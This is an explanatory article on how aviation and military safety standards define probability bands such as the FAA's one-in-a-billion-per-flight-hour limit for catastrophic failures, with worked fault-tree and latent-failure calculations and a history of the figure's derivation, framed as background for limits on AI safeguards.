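# Order-of-magnitude probability categories in aviation and military safety standards, and their use for AI safeguards

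## What is a probability category, and what is it a probability of?

A probability category is a range of likelihoods that engineers treat as a single grade, usually spanning a factor of ten or more. Safety standards for aircraft, weapons and industrial plant use these categories to limit how often dangerous failures may happen. The worse the outcome, the less likely the failure must be. Whether AI safeguards could have similar limits depends on what the numbers mean in fields that already use them, and on what each number is a probability of.

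The best-known case is the limit on the worst failures of large passenger aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the design rule, requires every "catastrophic" failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any single failure from causing one. Catastrophic here means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rule doesn't quantify "extremely improbable", but the guidance published alongside it, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts it at an average probability per flight hour "on the order of" 10^-9 (one in a billion) or less.

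10^-9 means 1 divided by 10 nine times, or 0.000000001. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, which engineers call an order of magnitude, so a failure with a probability of 10^-7 per hour is a hundred times more likely than one at 10^-9 per hour.

A sharp limit would be easier to enforce than a band, but the standards use bands mostly because the data could not support a sharp limit. The FAA concedes that component failure rates are rarely precise enough to give accurate probabilities for whole failure conditions. It deliberately draws the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk as a thick line, and for the rarest category it will accept a calculated probability up to three times the nominal limit. The difference between 1.0 and 1.4 in a billion is within the noise of these estimates.

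A band can also be part of a design rule. The severity of a failure condition determines how likely it may be and how deeply engineers must analyze it for the regulator. Minor failure conditions need no calculation, while catastrophic ones normally need a detailed one. The drawback is that bands are coarse. Failure conditions at 2 × 10^-7 and 9 × 10^-6 per flight hour are both classed as "remote", although the second is 45 times as likely as the first.

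### Failure conditions and severity

The FAA uses "failure" for something that happens to a part, such as a pump stopping or a sensor sending a wrong value. A failure condition is a state of the whole aircraft or system, caused by one or more failures, that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. The aviation limits apply to failure conditions. The distinction matters because a very complicated machine may have only a few failure conditions. The FAA's example is a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software and interfaces may be complex, but its potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict windshear.

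Severity is a grade for a failure condition's effect on people and on the margin of safety. Engineers assign it before they calculate anything, taking account of the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew could do about the failure. A fault that only inconveniences passengers has no probability limit, the most severe failures are assigned to the one-in-a-billion band, and there are intermediate grades between them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2016), the rule for small aircraft, describes a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between average probability and severity. Because the FAA puts no numbers on harm, this relationship is looser than a rule of constant expected harm, under which an outcome a hundred times worse would have to be a hundred times rarer.

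### Rate, probability and exposure

People use "rate" and "probability" interchangeably in this field, and for very rare events they usually get away with it. A rate is an expected number of events per unit of exposure, such as failures per flight hour. It has a unit and it can exceed one. A probability has no unit, cannot exceed one, and refers to a particular event within a particular stretch of exposure. For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of at least one failure in a time t is

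P = 1 − e^(−λt),

which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small.

Suppose an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, or 90,000 hours in all. (MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an anonymous mathematical treatment of the aviation rules, takes 100,000 hours to be longer than an aircraft's life.) An aircraft has many failure conditions. If one of them has a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour, its probability over the aircraft's lifetime is 10^-9 × 90,000 = 9 × 10^-5, or about 9 in 100,000. For a fleet of a thousand such aircraft, the expected number of occurrences is 0.09, so there is roughly a 9 percent chance that this failure condition ever occurs on any of them.

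At higher rates, λt is no longer a good approximation of the probability of at least one failure. A failure rate of 10^-5 per hour gives λt = 0.9 over the same life, but the true probability is about 59 percent. At 10^-3 per hour, λt is 90, which is the expected number of failures and cannot be a probability.

The quantity in the aircraft guidance, "average probability per flight hour", works like a rate, despite its name. The FAA defines it as the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, engineers calculate the probability for a typical flight of average length and divide it by that length in hours. According to MathPages, the division is meant to hold short-haul and long-haul aircraft to the same standard. Large airliners all cruise at about 500 miles per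 hour, so an equal risk per hour means a roughly equal risk per passenger mile, whether the average flight lasts one hour or ten.

Dividing by the average flight length can understate the risk of a failure that matters only at one moment, such as landing. Suppose a landing failure has a probability of 4 × 10^-9 per flight, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts five hours. Dividing by five hours gives 0.8 × 10^-9 per hour, which is within the limit. But the aircraft lands once per flight however long it has been in the air, and the FAA requires the applicant to divide by one hour instead, which gives 4 × 10^-9, over the limit. MathPages, working from a draft of the guidance, argues that the ordinary division should hold even when the risk is concentrated in one phase, but the text that the FAA issued in 2024 explicitly requires the stricter calculation.

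Other equipment, such as the fire-suppression system in a cargo hold, acts only when needed, so the natural measure is failures per demand, meaning per occasion on which it is called on to act. Comparing this figure with an hourly one requires knowing how often demands occur. The FAA lists 4 × 10^-8 per flight as an accepted probability for a cargo compartment fire. If the suppression system failed on one call in a hundred, the probability of an unsuppressed fire would be 4 × 10^-10 per flight, which is less than one in a billion. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, therefore keeps separate measures for equipment that acts on demand and equipment that works continuously.

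A safeguard with a low probability of failure per demand can still fail often if demands are frequent. Suppose a filter on an AI model misses one harmful request in a million. At ten harmful requests a day, the first miss should take centuries, but at ten million a day there will be about ten misses daily.

Finally, probability can be counted over the lifetime of an item. The definitions that the FAA added in 2024 to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards* (1964) describe a "remote" failure condition as one not anticipated to occur to each aircraft during its entire operational life, though it may occur several times across a number of aircraft. An "extremely improbable" condition is one not anticipated during the total life of all aircraft of the type. Military engineers also grade hazards by severity and probability level, under *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's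 system safety standard. Lifetime counts are easy to picture, but they don't show how long the lifetime is. A probability of one in a million over a life of 10 hours is a rate of 10^-7 per hour, while over 100,000 hours it is 10^-11 per hour.

### A fault tree with two parts

Engineers calculate a figure such as 10^-9 from the failure rates of parts, not from observed failures of whole aircraft. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down through logic gates to basic failures.

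If an aircraft has two instrument channels that each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and its flights last 2.5 hours, each channel has a probability of 2.5 × 10^-5 of failing during a flight. If losing either channel would cause the top event, an OR gate joins them and the probabilities add, to 5 × 10^-5 per flight. The exact probability is this sum minus the tiny chance that both fail, but MathPages notes that engineers often use the plain sum because it can only overestimate the probability. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, expresses the same logic in terms of survival, where the chance that all the parts in a chain keep working is the product of their separate chances of working.

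If the top event needs both channels to fail, the gate is an AND gate and the probabilities multiply: 2.5 × 10^-5 times itself is 6.25 × 10^-10 per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 2.5 × 10^-10 per flight hour. Two parts of ordinary reliability, each failing about once in 100,000 hours, therefore fail together less than once in a billion flight hours. The channel rates could come from records, but the combined figure is calculated and holds only if the two failures are independent. If the applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats it as a single failure, and the probabilities cannot be multiplied.

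The arithmetic also depends on how long a failure can go unnoticed. One of the FAA's worked examples combines an active failure at 10^-7 per hour with a latent failure, one that nobody detects when it happens, at 4 × 10^-6 per hour. Mechanics check for the latent failure only every 1,000 hours. Over a 2.5-hour flight, the active failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7. For the latent failure, the FAA uses the worst case, a flight just before the next check is due, which gives a probability of 4 × 10^-3. The product is 10^-9 per flight, or 4 × 10^-10 per flight hour. Checking before every flight would reduce that by a factor of 400 without changing either component. With the 1,000-hour interval, the combination still violates a separate limit on latent failures. Averaging over all the flights between checks, as MathPages does, would roughly halve the FAA's product, a difference well within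 the tolerance the FAA allows on the limit.

### Random and systematic failures

All of this arithmetic assumes random hardware failures, which are physical breakdowns such as a seized bearing or a burned-out circuit. No one can predict when a given unit will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of units is steady enough to estimate. The FAA asks applicants to use the rate from the middle of a component's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in.

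A systematic failure is caused by a mistake, such as a wrong requirement, a design flaw, a software bug or a faulty maintenance procedure, and it recurs whenever its trigger does. If both instrument channels run the same flawed program, an input that makes one fail will make the other fail at the same moment, so the 2.5 × 10^-10 calculated for the AND gate does not apply. A systematic failure does have a probability, because its trigger occurs at random. But estimating that probability would require knowing which inputs are triggers and how often they occur, and engineers who knew that would remove the flaw.

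The FAA therefore does not define errors as failures, though they may cause failures or influence their effects. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors that becomes more rigorous as the severity of what could go wrong increases. Besides software errors, the FAA declines to quantify flight-crew error, because it does not consider numerical estimates feasible at present. In its 2024 rule, it also exempted certain flight-control jams from the probability requirements because calculating numbers for them is not practical.

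### What engineers do with a band

The same probability band can be a design target or a measured result. Before a system exists, designers start from a target of 10^-9 for the top event and work down the fault tree, deciding how reliable each part must be, how many copies to fit and how often mechanics should check them. Once the system is in use, failures can be counted to estimate the actual rate. For example, three failures of a pump in 300,000 hours of service suggest a rate near 10^-5 per hour, with a wide margin of error because there are so few events.

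A band can also express a judgement. The FAA describes its verbal and numerical probability terms as aids to engineering judgement. For a very simple and conventional installation, it may accept experienced judgement, without any calculation, as enough to call a catastrophic failure condition extremely improbable. The band then reflects what competent people believe about a familiar design, so writing it as "10^-9" would be misleading.

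Most of the confusion comes from mistaking one use for another, especially from treating a target that a design meets by calculation as an observed frequency. The FAA warns in its guidance that its numbers are not goals or expectations for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10^-9 is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

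## What must be shown before a failure counts as "extremely improbable" in an airliner?

Before the FAA will accept a catastrophic failure condition as extremely improbable, a manufacturer must show more than a calculated probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The aircraft must also survive any single failure, however unlikely. Under a rule in force since September 2024, it must meet separate limits on failures that can stay hidden from one flight to the next. In the FAA's own worked example, a design achieves the one-in-a-billion figure but still breaks this rule.

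The binding text is section 25.1309 of the Code of Federal Regulations, with definitions in section 25.4. The accompanying circular, AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others. The verbal categories are therefore legally binding, but the numbers attached to them are guidance. The FAA says that meeting the numbers provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

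### Five severities and their bands

Engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned, and assign every resulting failure condition to one of five classes.

| Class | Effect on aircraft and crew | Effect on other people | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
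| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work | Physical discomfort | Probable | 10^-3 or less, but above 10^-5 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less, but above 10^-7 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too distressed or overloaded to rely on | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less, but above 10^-9 |
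| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft, with the crew dead or incapacitated | Two or more deaths | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

A "probable" failure condition is one that engineers expect at least once in the life of each aircraft. An "extremely remote" one may occur a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of the type. These verbal definitions match the numerical ones well for a fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 90,000 hours. A condition with a probability of 10^-7 per hour would occur about nine times across that fleet, and one at 10^-9 would probably never occur. With ten thousand such aircraft, the expected number of occurrences at 10^-9 rises to 0.9, and "not anticipated to occur" is no longer accurate. The FAA asks for a conservative case that the condition will not occur in the entire life of the type, so a manufacturer expecting a very large fleet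 has reason to aim below 10^-9 per hour.

The probability limit is a hundred times stricter for catastrophic failures than for hazardous ones, but the boundary between the two categories is not precise. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because this would have departed from industry practice and from the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). After manufacturers objected, the FAA also dropped a draft note that defined a "small number" of deaths as one. Applicants have long drawn the line differently depending on the size of the aircraft, the number of people on board and the size of the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept that.

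The numerical limits are also approximate. The phrase "on the order of" allows a factor of two for remote conditions and a factor of three for the two rarer categories, so the working ceilings are 2 × 10^-5, 3 × 10^-7 and 3 × 10^-9 per flight hour. The FAA may accept a larger factor case by case at the lowest probabilities, where many features of the method can change the result. In return, it expects applicants to treat uncertainty in their failure rates conservatively.

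### Why a single failure cannot qualify

Engineers must assume that any single part or connection can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. If the failure of one valve alone could bring down the aircraft, the design would not comply, even if the valve's calculated failure rate were 10^-12 per hour, a thousand times lower than the numerical limit.

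The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe protects against errors in the probability estimates. The FAA considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to establish that something is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too variable and uncertain. If only one part prevents a disaster, a bad estimate for that part is enough to invalidate the whole case, whereas a second, independent part would still provide protection. The FAA inadvertently deleted the ban from this section of the regulations in 1970, but manufacturers continued to follow it, and the 2024 rule explicitly restores it.

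The exceptions are narrow. An applicant may set aside a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen, but the FAA forbids using probabilistic methods to reach that conclusion. A single failure may also be acceptable if it is dangerous only in conditions that are extremely remote. In limited cases, a protective system without a backup may guard against an outside event, as fire protection does in a cargo hold. Any single failure that disables the protection must then meet the criteria for a major failure condition.

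Checking parts one at a time can miss some single failures that lead to a catastrophe. One failure can cause others, and a shared cause can disable both a part and the barrier meant to contain its failure. Engineers who list only the usual ways a part can fail may also miss an obscure one, such as the circular's example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can defeat the monitor. The FAA therefore recommends using a fault tree to work down from the catastrophic event, as well as working up from the parts.

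### The calculation in four steps

For combinations of failures, the circular gives a calculation that assumes an aircraft's life is a sequence of identical average flights.

Engineers first work out how long an average flight lasts. They divide the fleet's expected flight hours by the number of flights, add taxi time where appropriate, and split the result into phases such as climb, cruise and landing.

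They then calculate the probability of the failure condition on a particular flight. If a part is known to be working at the start, and its failure rate is λ₁ during a first phase of length T₁, λ₂ during the second, and so on, the probability that it fails during the flight is

P = 1 − e^−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + … + λₙTₙ).

If nobody knows the part's condition at the start, engineers must include the chance that it had already failed. Writing p for the probability of failure during one flight, the probability that the part has failed by the end of flight k is

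P_k = P_(k−1) + (1 − P_(k−1)) × p.

The probability that a part has failed unnoticed grows with every flight until someone checks it, which resets the probability to zero. Engineers use the fault tree to combine the parts' failure probabilities into the probability of the whole failure condition on each flight.

The third step is to average the probabilities for all N flights in the period. The last step is to divide that average by the average flight length in hours and compare the result with the band.

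The parts' failure probabilities have to be combined before they are averaged over the check interval. A single hidden part's average failure probability is half its value just before the check. For two hidden parts with the same check interval, MathPages derives a factor of one third, not the quarter that comes from multiplying two halves, because both parts are most likely to have failed late in the interval. For example, if two parts each fail once in a million hours and are checked every 1,000 nine-hour flights, each reaches a failure probability of 9 × 10^-3 just before the check. One third of their product is 2.7 × 10^-5, and dividing by nine hours gives 3 × 10^-6 per flight hour, which is in the "remote" band and 3,000 times too high for a catastrophic condition.

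The result also depends on how likely the aircraft is to meet certain conditions in flight. Engineers usually have to assume that it will meet any condition for which they designed it, such as flight on instruments, but the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some rarer events. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, it lists both 10^-2 per flight, from observation in service, and 4 × 10^-6 per flight, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. An applicant who multiplied the probability of a broken warning system by the first figure would get a result 2,500 times higher than one who used the second.

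The FAA does not quantify crew error, so the calculation treats pilots more crudely. Engineers may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if the crew can recognize it and the response does not overload them. Applicants are supposed to check that assumption with pilots and human-factors specialists, and to test complicated situations in simulators or in flight.

### A disputed formula

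The published version of the averaging step contains an error. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose anonymous author helped update the industry's safety-assessment guide, ARP 4761, reports that the FAA rewrote the step after the public had commented on a correct draft. The 2022 draft, like EASA's guidance, averaged the failure condition's probability over all N flights. For parts that start a flight in an unknown condition, the published formula instead divides the probability for a single unspecified flight by N.

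The formula in the FAA's circular does have this form, although the sentence introducing it still describes a sum over all the flights. The difference can be large. Suppose a hidden part fails at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour, on an aircraft whose flights last 2.5 hours, and is checked every 1,000 hours, or 400 flights. On the last flight before the check, the probability that it has failed is 4 × 10^-3. Dividing that by 400 gives 10^-5 per flight, or 4 × 10^-6 per hour, which is the part's failure rate regardless of the check interval. The average over the 400 flights is about 2 × 10^-3 per flight, 200 times higher.

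That arithmetic supports MathPages' suspicion that whoever rewrote the step wanted to measure how often a hidden failure arises, even though the danger depends on how long it lasts. MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk* gives the example of a hidden condition that arises seven times in a fleet's life and leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. The fleet makes 70 flights in that state if mechanics find the condition after 10 flights each time, and 70,000 if they find it after 10,000, although the failure rate is the same.

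MathPages' conclusion that applicants cannot use the appendix at all seems too strong, because engineers can follow the introductory sentence and ignore the formula, or propose EASA's version as another acceptable method. The error is most likely to cause trouble for major failure conditions, because many of these are entirely hidden and the new limits on hidden failures do not cover them.

### Limits on hidden failures

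A fleet's average risk over its life can look acceptable even though some aircraft spend long periods one failure away from disaster. The FAA attributes the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004 to a hidden failure followed by a second one. It later ordered a third lock on the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, so that a catastrophe would require three failures.

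The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical, for example by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. Otherwise, they must minimize the time a failure can stay hidden, and the FAA prefers automatic tests to maintenance checks at long intervals. The FAA suggests a limit of 1/1000 for the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks as an acceptable standard.

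The FAA had proposed to make that figure binding for every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if four or five other failures had to occur before anyone was in danger. The FAA then moved the figure into the guidance and exempted systems that would meet their probability targets even if the hidden failure had already happened.

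The figure remains binding for the most dangerous case, a catastrophe that takes only two failures, at least one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. Here the manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance is impractical, and then meet two numerical limits:

- **Residual risk.** Once the hidden failure has happened, the combined probability of all the failures that could complete the catastrophe must be remote, on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour or less.
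- **Latency.** For each failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the hidden failures that combine with it must add up to no more than 1/1000.

These limits apply on top of the one-in-a-billion requirement. A pair of failures at both limits would have a probability of 10^-5 × 10^-3, or 10^-8 per flight hour, which is ten times too high. The FAA notes that if the hidden failure has a probability of 10^-3, the other failure must have a rate of about 10^-6 per hour. If the other failure has a rate of 10^-5 per hour, the hidden one must have a probability of 10^-4.

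EASA adopted matching limits in January 2020, so the FAA expects little extra cost for manufacturers that already have to satisfy both regulators. The rules still differ slightly. The European rule uses the term "redundancy", while the FAA chose "fault tolerance" so that it would not appear to require duplicate equipment. EASA exempts jammed flight controls only from the ban on single failures, while the FAA also exempts them from the probability requirements.

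### A design that meets 10^-9 and still fails

The circular's worked example applies the limits to a fault tree with seven minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the catastrophe. The average flight lasts 2.5 hours. In the table below, A marks an active failure, which can arise only during the flight, and L marks a latent one. The probability in brackets is the failure rate multiplied by the flight time for active failures, and by the time between checks for latent ones.

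| Cut set | Failures that must combine | Probability per flight | Limits on hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (2.5 × 10^-7), L1 (4 × 10^-3) | 1.0 × 10^-9 | Fails: L1 is above 1/1000 |
| 2 | A2 (5 × 10^-5), L3 (10^-5) | 5.0 × 10^-10 | Fails: A2 is above 10^-5 per hour |
| 3 | A4 (2.5 × 10^-5), L3 (10^-5) | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Fails: A2 and A4 together are above 10^-5 per hour |
| 4 | A4 (2.5 × 10^-5), L5 (10^-5) | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Passes |
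| 5 | A2 (5 × 10^-5), A5 (2.5 × 10^-6) | 1.25 × 10^-10 | Do not apply: no latent failure |
| 6 | A3 (1.6 × 10^-6), L4 (10^-6) | 1.6 × 10^-12 | Passes |
| 7 | A2 (5 × 10^-5), L1 (4 × 10^-3), L2 (5 × 10^-4) | 1.0 × 10^-10 | Do not apply: three failures |

The seven probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 8.9 × 10^-10 per flight hour, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition even without the factor of three. The sum also overestimates the risk, because it uses the probability each latent failure reaches just before a check. Averaging over all flights, as in the third step of the calculation, would lower the total to about 5 × 10^-10.

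But the design fails on three of the seven cut sets. The first is the easiest to fix. Checking L1 every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would reduce its probability to 1/1000.

More frequent maintenance would not be enough for the second, unless it meant a check before every flight. The residual-risk limit assumes that L3 has already failed, so checking every five hours instead of every ten makes no difference. The result depends on A2's failure rate, which is 2 × 10^-5 per hour. The FAA rejects this rate, even though it is exactly twice the limit and the circular elsewhere allows a factor of two for remote conditions.

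That inconsistency does not affect the outcome, because the third cut set exceeds the limit either way. A4 fails at exactly 10^-5 per hour and would pass on its own, as it does in the fourth cut set. But once L3 has failed, a failure of either A2 or A4 would cause the catastrophe, and their rates total 3 × 10^-5 per hour, which is too high even with the factor of two. (The FAA's sum is 7.5 × 10^-5, because it adds probabilities per flight and labels them per hour.) The designers would have to make A2 more reliable, add another layer of protection, or make a failure of L3 evident within a single flight.

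### Smaller aircraft

All these figures apply to transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners. The FAA has separate guidance for small aircraft, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which sorts them into classes. In the revision that replaced the 1995 version, the FAA argued that small aircraft justified failure probabilities and software standards different from those for airliners. It wanted to make new safety equipment easier to install in private and other light aircraft, which it thought might improve safety overall. If an optional warning device had to meet an airliner's standard, it could be too expensive to install, and the pilot would then have no warning.

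However, small aircraft do not always get an easier target. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA planned to apply the full 10^-9 per hour target to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

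## Where did one in a billion per flight hour come from?

In the 1960s, British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the rate of severe airliner accidents at the time. They attributed a tenth of that rate to aircraft systems and divided that tenth equally among a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The accident rate and the tenth were rough estimates from experience, but the number of failure conditions was an assumption.

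### From words to numbers

The verbal standard is more than twenty years older than the number. The FAA has traced "extremely remote", the term that preceded "extremely improbable", to US regulations of November 1945. The term described a condition so unlikely that nobody expected it to occur in service on any transport aircraft.

Automatic landing led regulators to set numerical safety requirements. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) recounts that the landing systems of the early 1960s had so many connections and dependencies that they were not obviously safe. The older rules prescribed details, such as guards on chain sprockets, and left designers little room for new solutions. Regulators therefore began to specify a level of safety and let designers show, by analysis and tests, that their systems met it.

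*Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994) cites a paper on automatic landing that Britain's Air Registration Board issued in November 1961. According to *Autoland Development for the VC10* (Lumsden), the Board required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million. Elliott Brothers, which made the autopilot for the Vickers VC10 airliner, responded with two monitored autopilots, the second ready to take over from the first. If every loss of automatic control were fatal, a single autopilot would have to fail less than once in ten million landings to meet the requirement. With two independent autopilots, each could fail about once in 3,000 landings, which is a practical rate. However, the two were not fully independent, because the second was often slightly out of step when the first disconnected, and the jolt of the changeover made it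 disconnect too.

That target covered one maneuver and was set per landing. A limit per flight hour for all of an aircraft's systems came with Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner.

### The British derivation

The FAA sets out the reasoning in a historical appendix to its 2024 guidance. It has four steps:

1. Severe accidents happen about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6 per hour.
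2. Roughly 10 percent of them result from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, which gives 10^-7 per hour.
3. A new aircraft should do no worse, so the probabilities of all its catastrophic failure conditions should add up to no more than 10^-7 per hour.
4. An aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions. Dividing 10^-7 equally among them gives each a limit of 10^-9 per hour.

The Concorde standard contained only the first three steps. It gave numerical limits for the less severe categories, but its only number for catastrophic conditions was the total of 10^-7. It set no limit for an individual catastrophic condition because it relied on fail-safe design and its ban on single failures.

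EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets that total until engineers have analyzed all its systems together numerically. British regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical during Concorde's certification. They added the fourth step to the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the general code for other aircraft, so that engineers could assess one failure condition at a time. The ban on single failures remained, and the limit of 10^-9 applied only to combinations of failures.

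Tait cites the first part of the Concorde standard with a date of July 1969, so the fourth step probably came in the years just after. The FAA credits the work to the British Civil Aviation Authority, but the British papers Tait cites from 1961 to 1971 came from the Air Registration Board, whose role the Authority later took over.

### Into the American and European guidance

The FAA wrote its modern system safety criteria into regulation in 1970 but did not adopt the British numbers until September 1982, in its first circular on the subject. *Is it Safe?* (Tye and Lloyd, 1981) had already described system safety requirements as often taking the form of a maximum permissible probability.

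The 1982 circular classed aircraft functions as non-essential, essential or critical, where "critical" corresponded to the British "catastrophic". The FAA's 1988 revision, *AC 25.1309-1A*, kept the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour for catastrophic failure conditions. It used a single category, "improbable", for everything from 10^-5 to 10^-9 per flight hour, according to the bands reproduced by Daniels (2024) in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers. European regulators kept a separate "hazardous" class within that range, and the FAA added one in its 2024 circular, which left the catastrophic limit unchanged.

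The weakest step is the count of 100. The Joint Aviation Authorities, the European body that preceded EASA in this work, described it as an assumption made "arbitrarily" in their counterpart to the FAA circular of 1988, and EASA's current guidance uses the same word.

### Other accounts of the origin

Vincent reaches 10^-9 from a different starting point. Vincent writes that in the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, from all causes. Ten percent of that is four per ten million hours. Regulators tightened this to one per ten million because the aim was to improve safety, and dividing by 100 conditions again gives 10^-9. If they had held systems to the existing rate, each condition would have received 4 × 10^-9.

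Vincent's figure cannot be the original basis for the limit, because it uses an accident record more recent than the Concorde standard. It may explain how regulators later justified the limit. The two accident rates need not conflict, since EASA counts only serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes, while Vincent counts accidents from every cause. But in the FAA's account a new design must match the existing record, while in Vincent's it must improve on that record fourfold.

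Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, derives the limit without using an accident rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10^7 flight hours. If each of ten subsystems has ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these 100 failures should occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10^-9 per hour.

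Rushby's source is a page of *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published. Ladkin (2024), in the same discussion as Daniels, quotes the passage. Lloyd and Tye were checking whether the existing limit of 10^-9 was reasonable, and Rushby turned their check into a derivation of the limit. Lloyd and Tye multiply 10^-9 by 100 conditions to get 10^-7, which for a fleet of 100 aircraft would mean one catastrophe in "30 odd years". They consider this close to "virtually never".

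| Account | Starts from | Limit for all systems, per hour | How it reaches 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA and EASA | One severe accident per million hours | 10^-7, a tenth of the starting rate | Divides by 100 conditions |
| Vincent | Four accidents per million hours | 10^-7, a quarter of the systems' share | Divides by 100 conditions |
| Rushby | A fleet that flies 10^7 hours | 10^-7, one event per fleet life | Divides by 100 failures |
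| Lloyd and Tye, quoted by Ladkin | The limit of 10^-9 itself | 10^-7, by multiplication | Starts with it |

The fleet argument also gives a weaker result than Rushby's wording suggests. At a total rate of 10^-7 per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over 10^7 hours is one, and the fleet has about a 37 percent chance of getting through its whole life without any.

All four accounts rely on the number 100. The FAA's account has the best historical support because it distinguishes what the Concorde standard contained from what regulators added later, and its chronology is consistent with Tait's dates.

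### How firm are the premises?

The starting rate of one per million hours is an order-of-magnitude figure, so the 10^-9 derived from it is no more precise. The starting rate also ties the limit to how safe flying was in one period. If severe accidents had fallen to one per ten million hours, the same four steps would give 10^-10. The British reasoned that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than existing ones. By that reasoning, the limit should have tightened as flying became safer.

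If systems had caused 20 percent of severe accidents instead of 10 percent, the same reasoning would have allowed each failure condition twice the probability, so a worse record would have produced a more lenient limit. The share also depends on how accidents are classified. If an instrument fails and the crew then mishandles the aircraft, investigators could attribute the accident to either the system or the crew.

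No one derived the count of 100 from an actual aircraft. The FAA gives it as a maximum, while EASA says "about" one hundred. Koopman (2024) remembered the number as perhaps ten, and suggested that modern aircraft may contain much more equipment that can fail catastrophically. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, the total would be 3 × 10^-7 per hour, three times what the derivation allows, even though each condition would meet its own limit.

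The count of catastrophic conditions also depends on how finely engineers divide them. Vincent notes that only a few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control or the loss of all cockpit displays while flying on instruments. If engineers treat loss of control as one condition, the combined probability of all its causes must stay within 10^-9 per flight hour. If they list ten kinds of control failure as separate conditions, each is allowed 10^-9, so the total allowance for the same outcome is 10^-8.

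The equal split keeps the total within 10^-7, because the probability that at least one of the hundred conditions occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, even if some share causes. But it does not account for how hard each condition is to prevent. Some will fall far below their 10^-9 limit with little effort, while others will only just meet it. If ten conditions were at 10^-9 and the other ninety at 10^-10, the total would be 1.9 × 10^-8, about a fifth of the 10^-7 allowed. An aircraft can therefore have more than 100 catastrophic conditions and stay within 10^-7.

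### What happens when the fleet grows

Lloyd and Tye's "virtually never" depended on a fleet of 100 aircraft. Ladkin contrasts this with more recent figures of 1,115 Boeing 787s in service and 11,000 to 12,000 Boeing 737s delivered, though not all of those 737s are still flying. The table below shows the effect of fleet size if each aircraft flies 100,000 hours in its life and has 100 catastrophic conditions, each with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour.

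| Aircraft of the type | Total flight hours | Expected occurrences of one condition | Expected catastrophes from all 100 | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^7 | 0.01 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10^8 | 0.1 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^9 | 1 | 100 | Practically zero |

The verbal definition, "not anticipated" in the life of the whole type, applies to each condition separately, but the risk to passengers depends on the total. With a thousand aircraft, a manufacturer could truthfully say that each of the hundred conditions will probably never happen, and should still expect ten catastrophes from them altogether.

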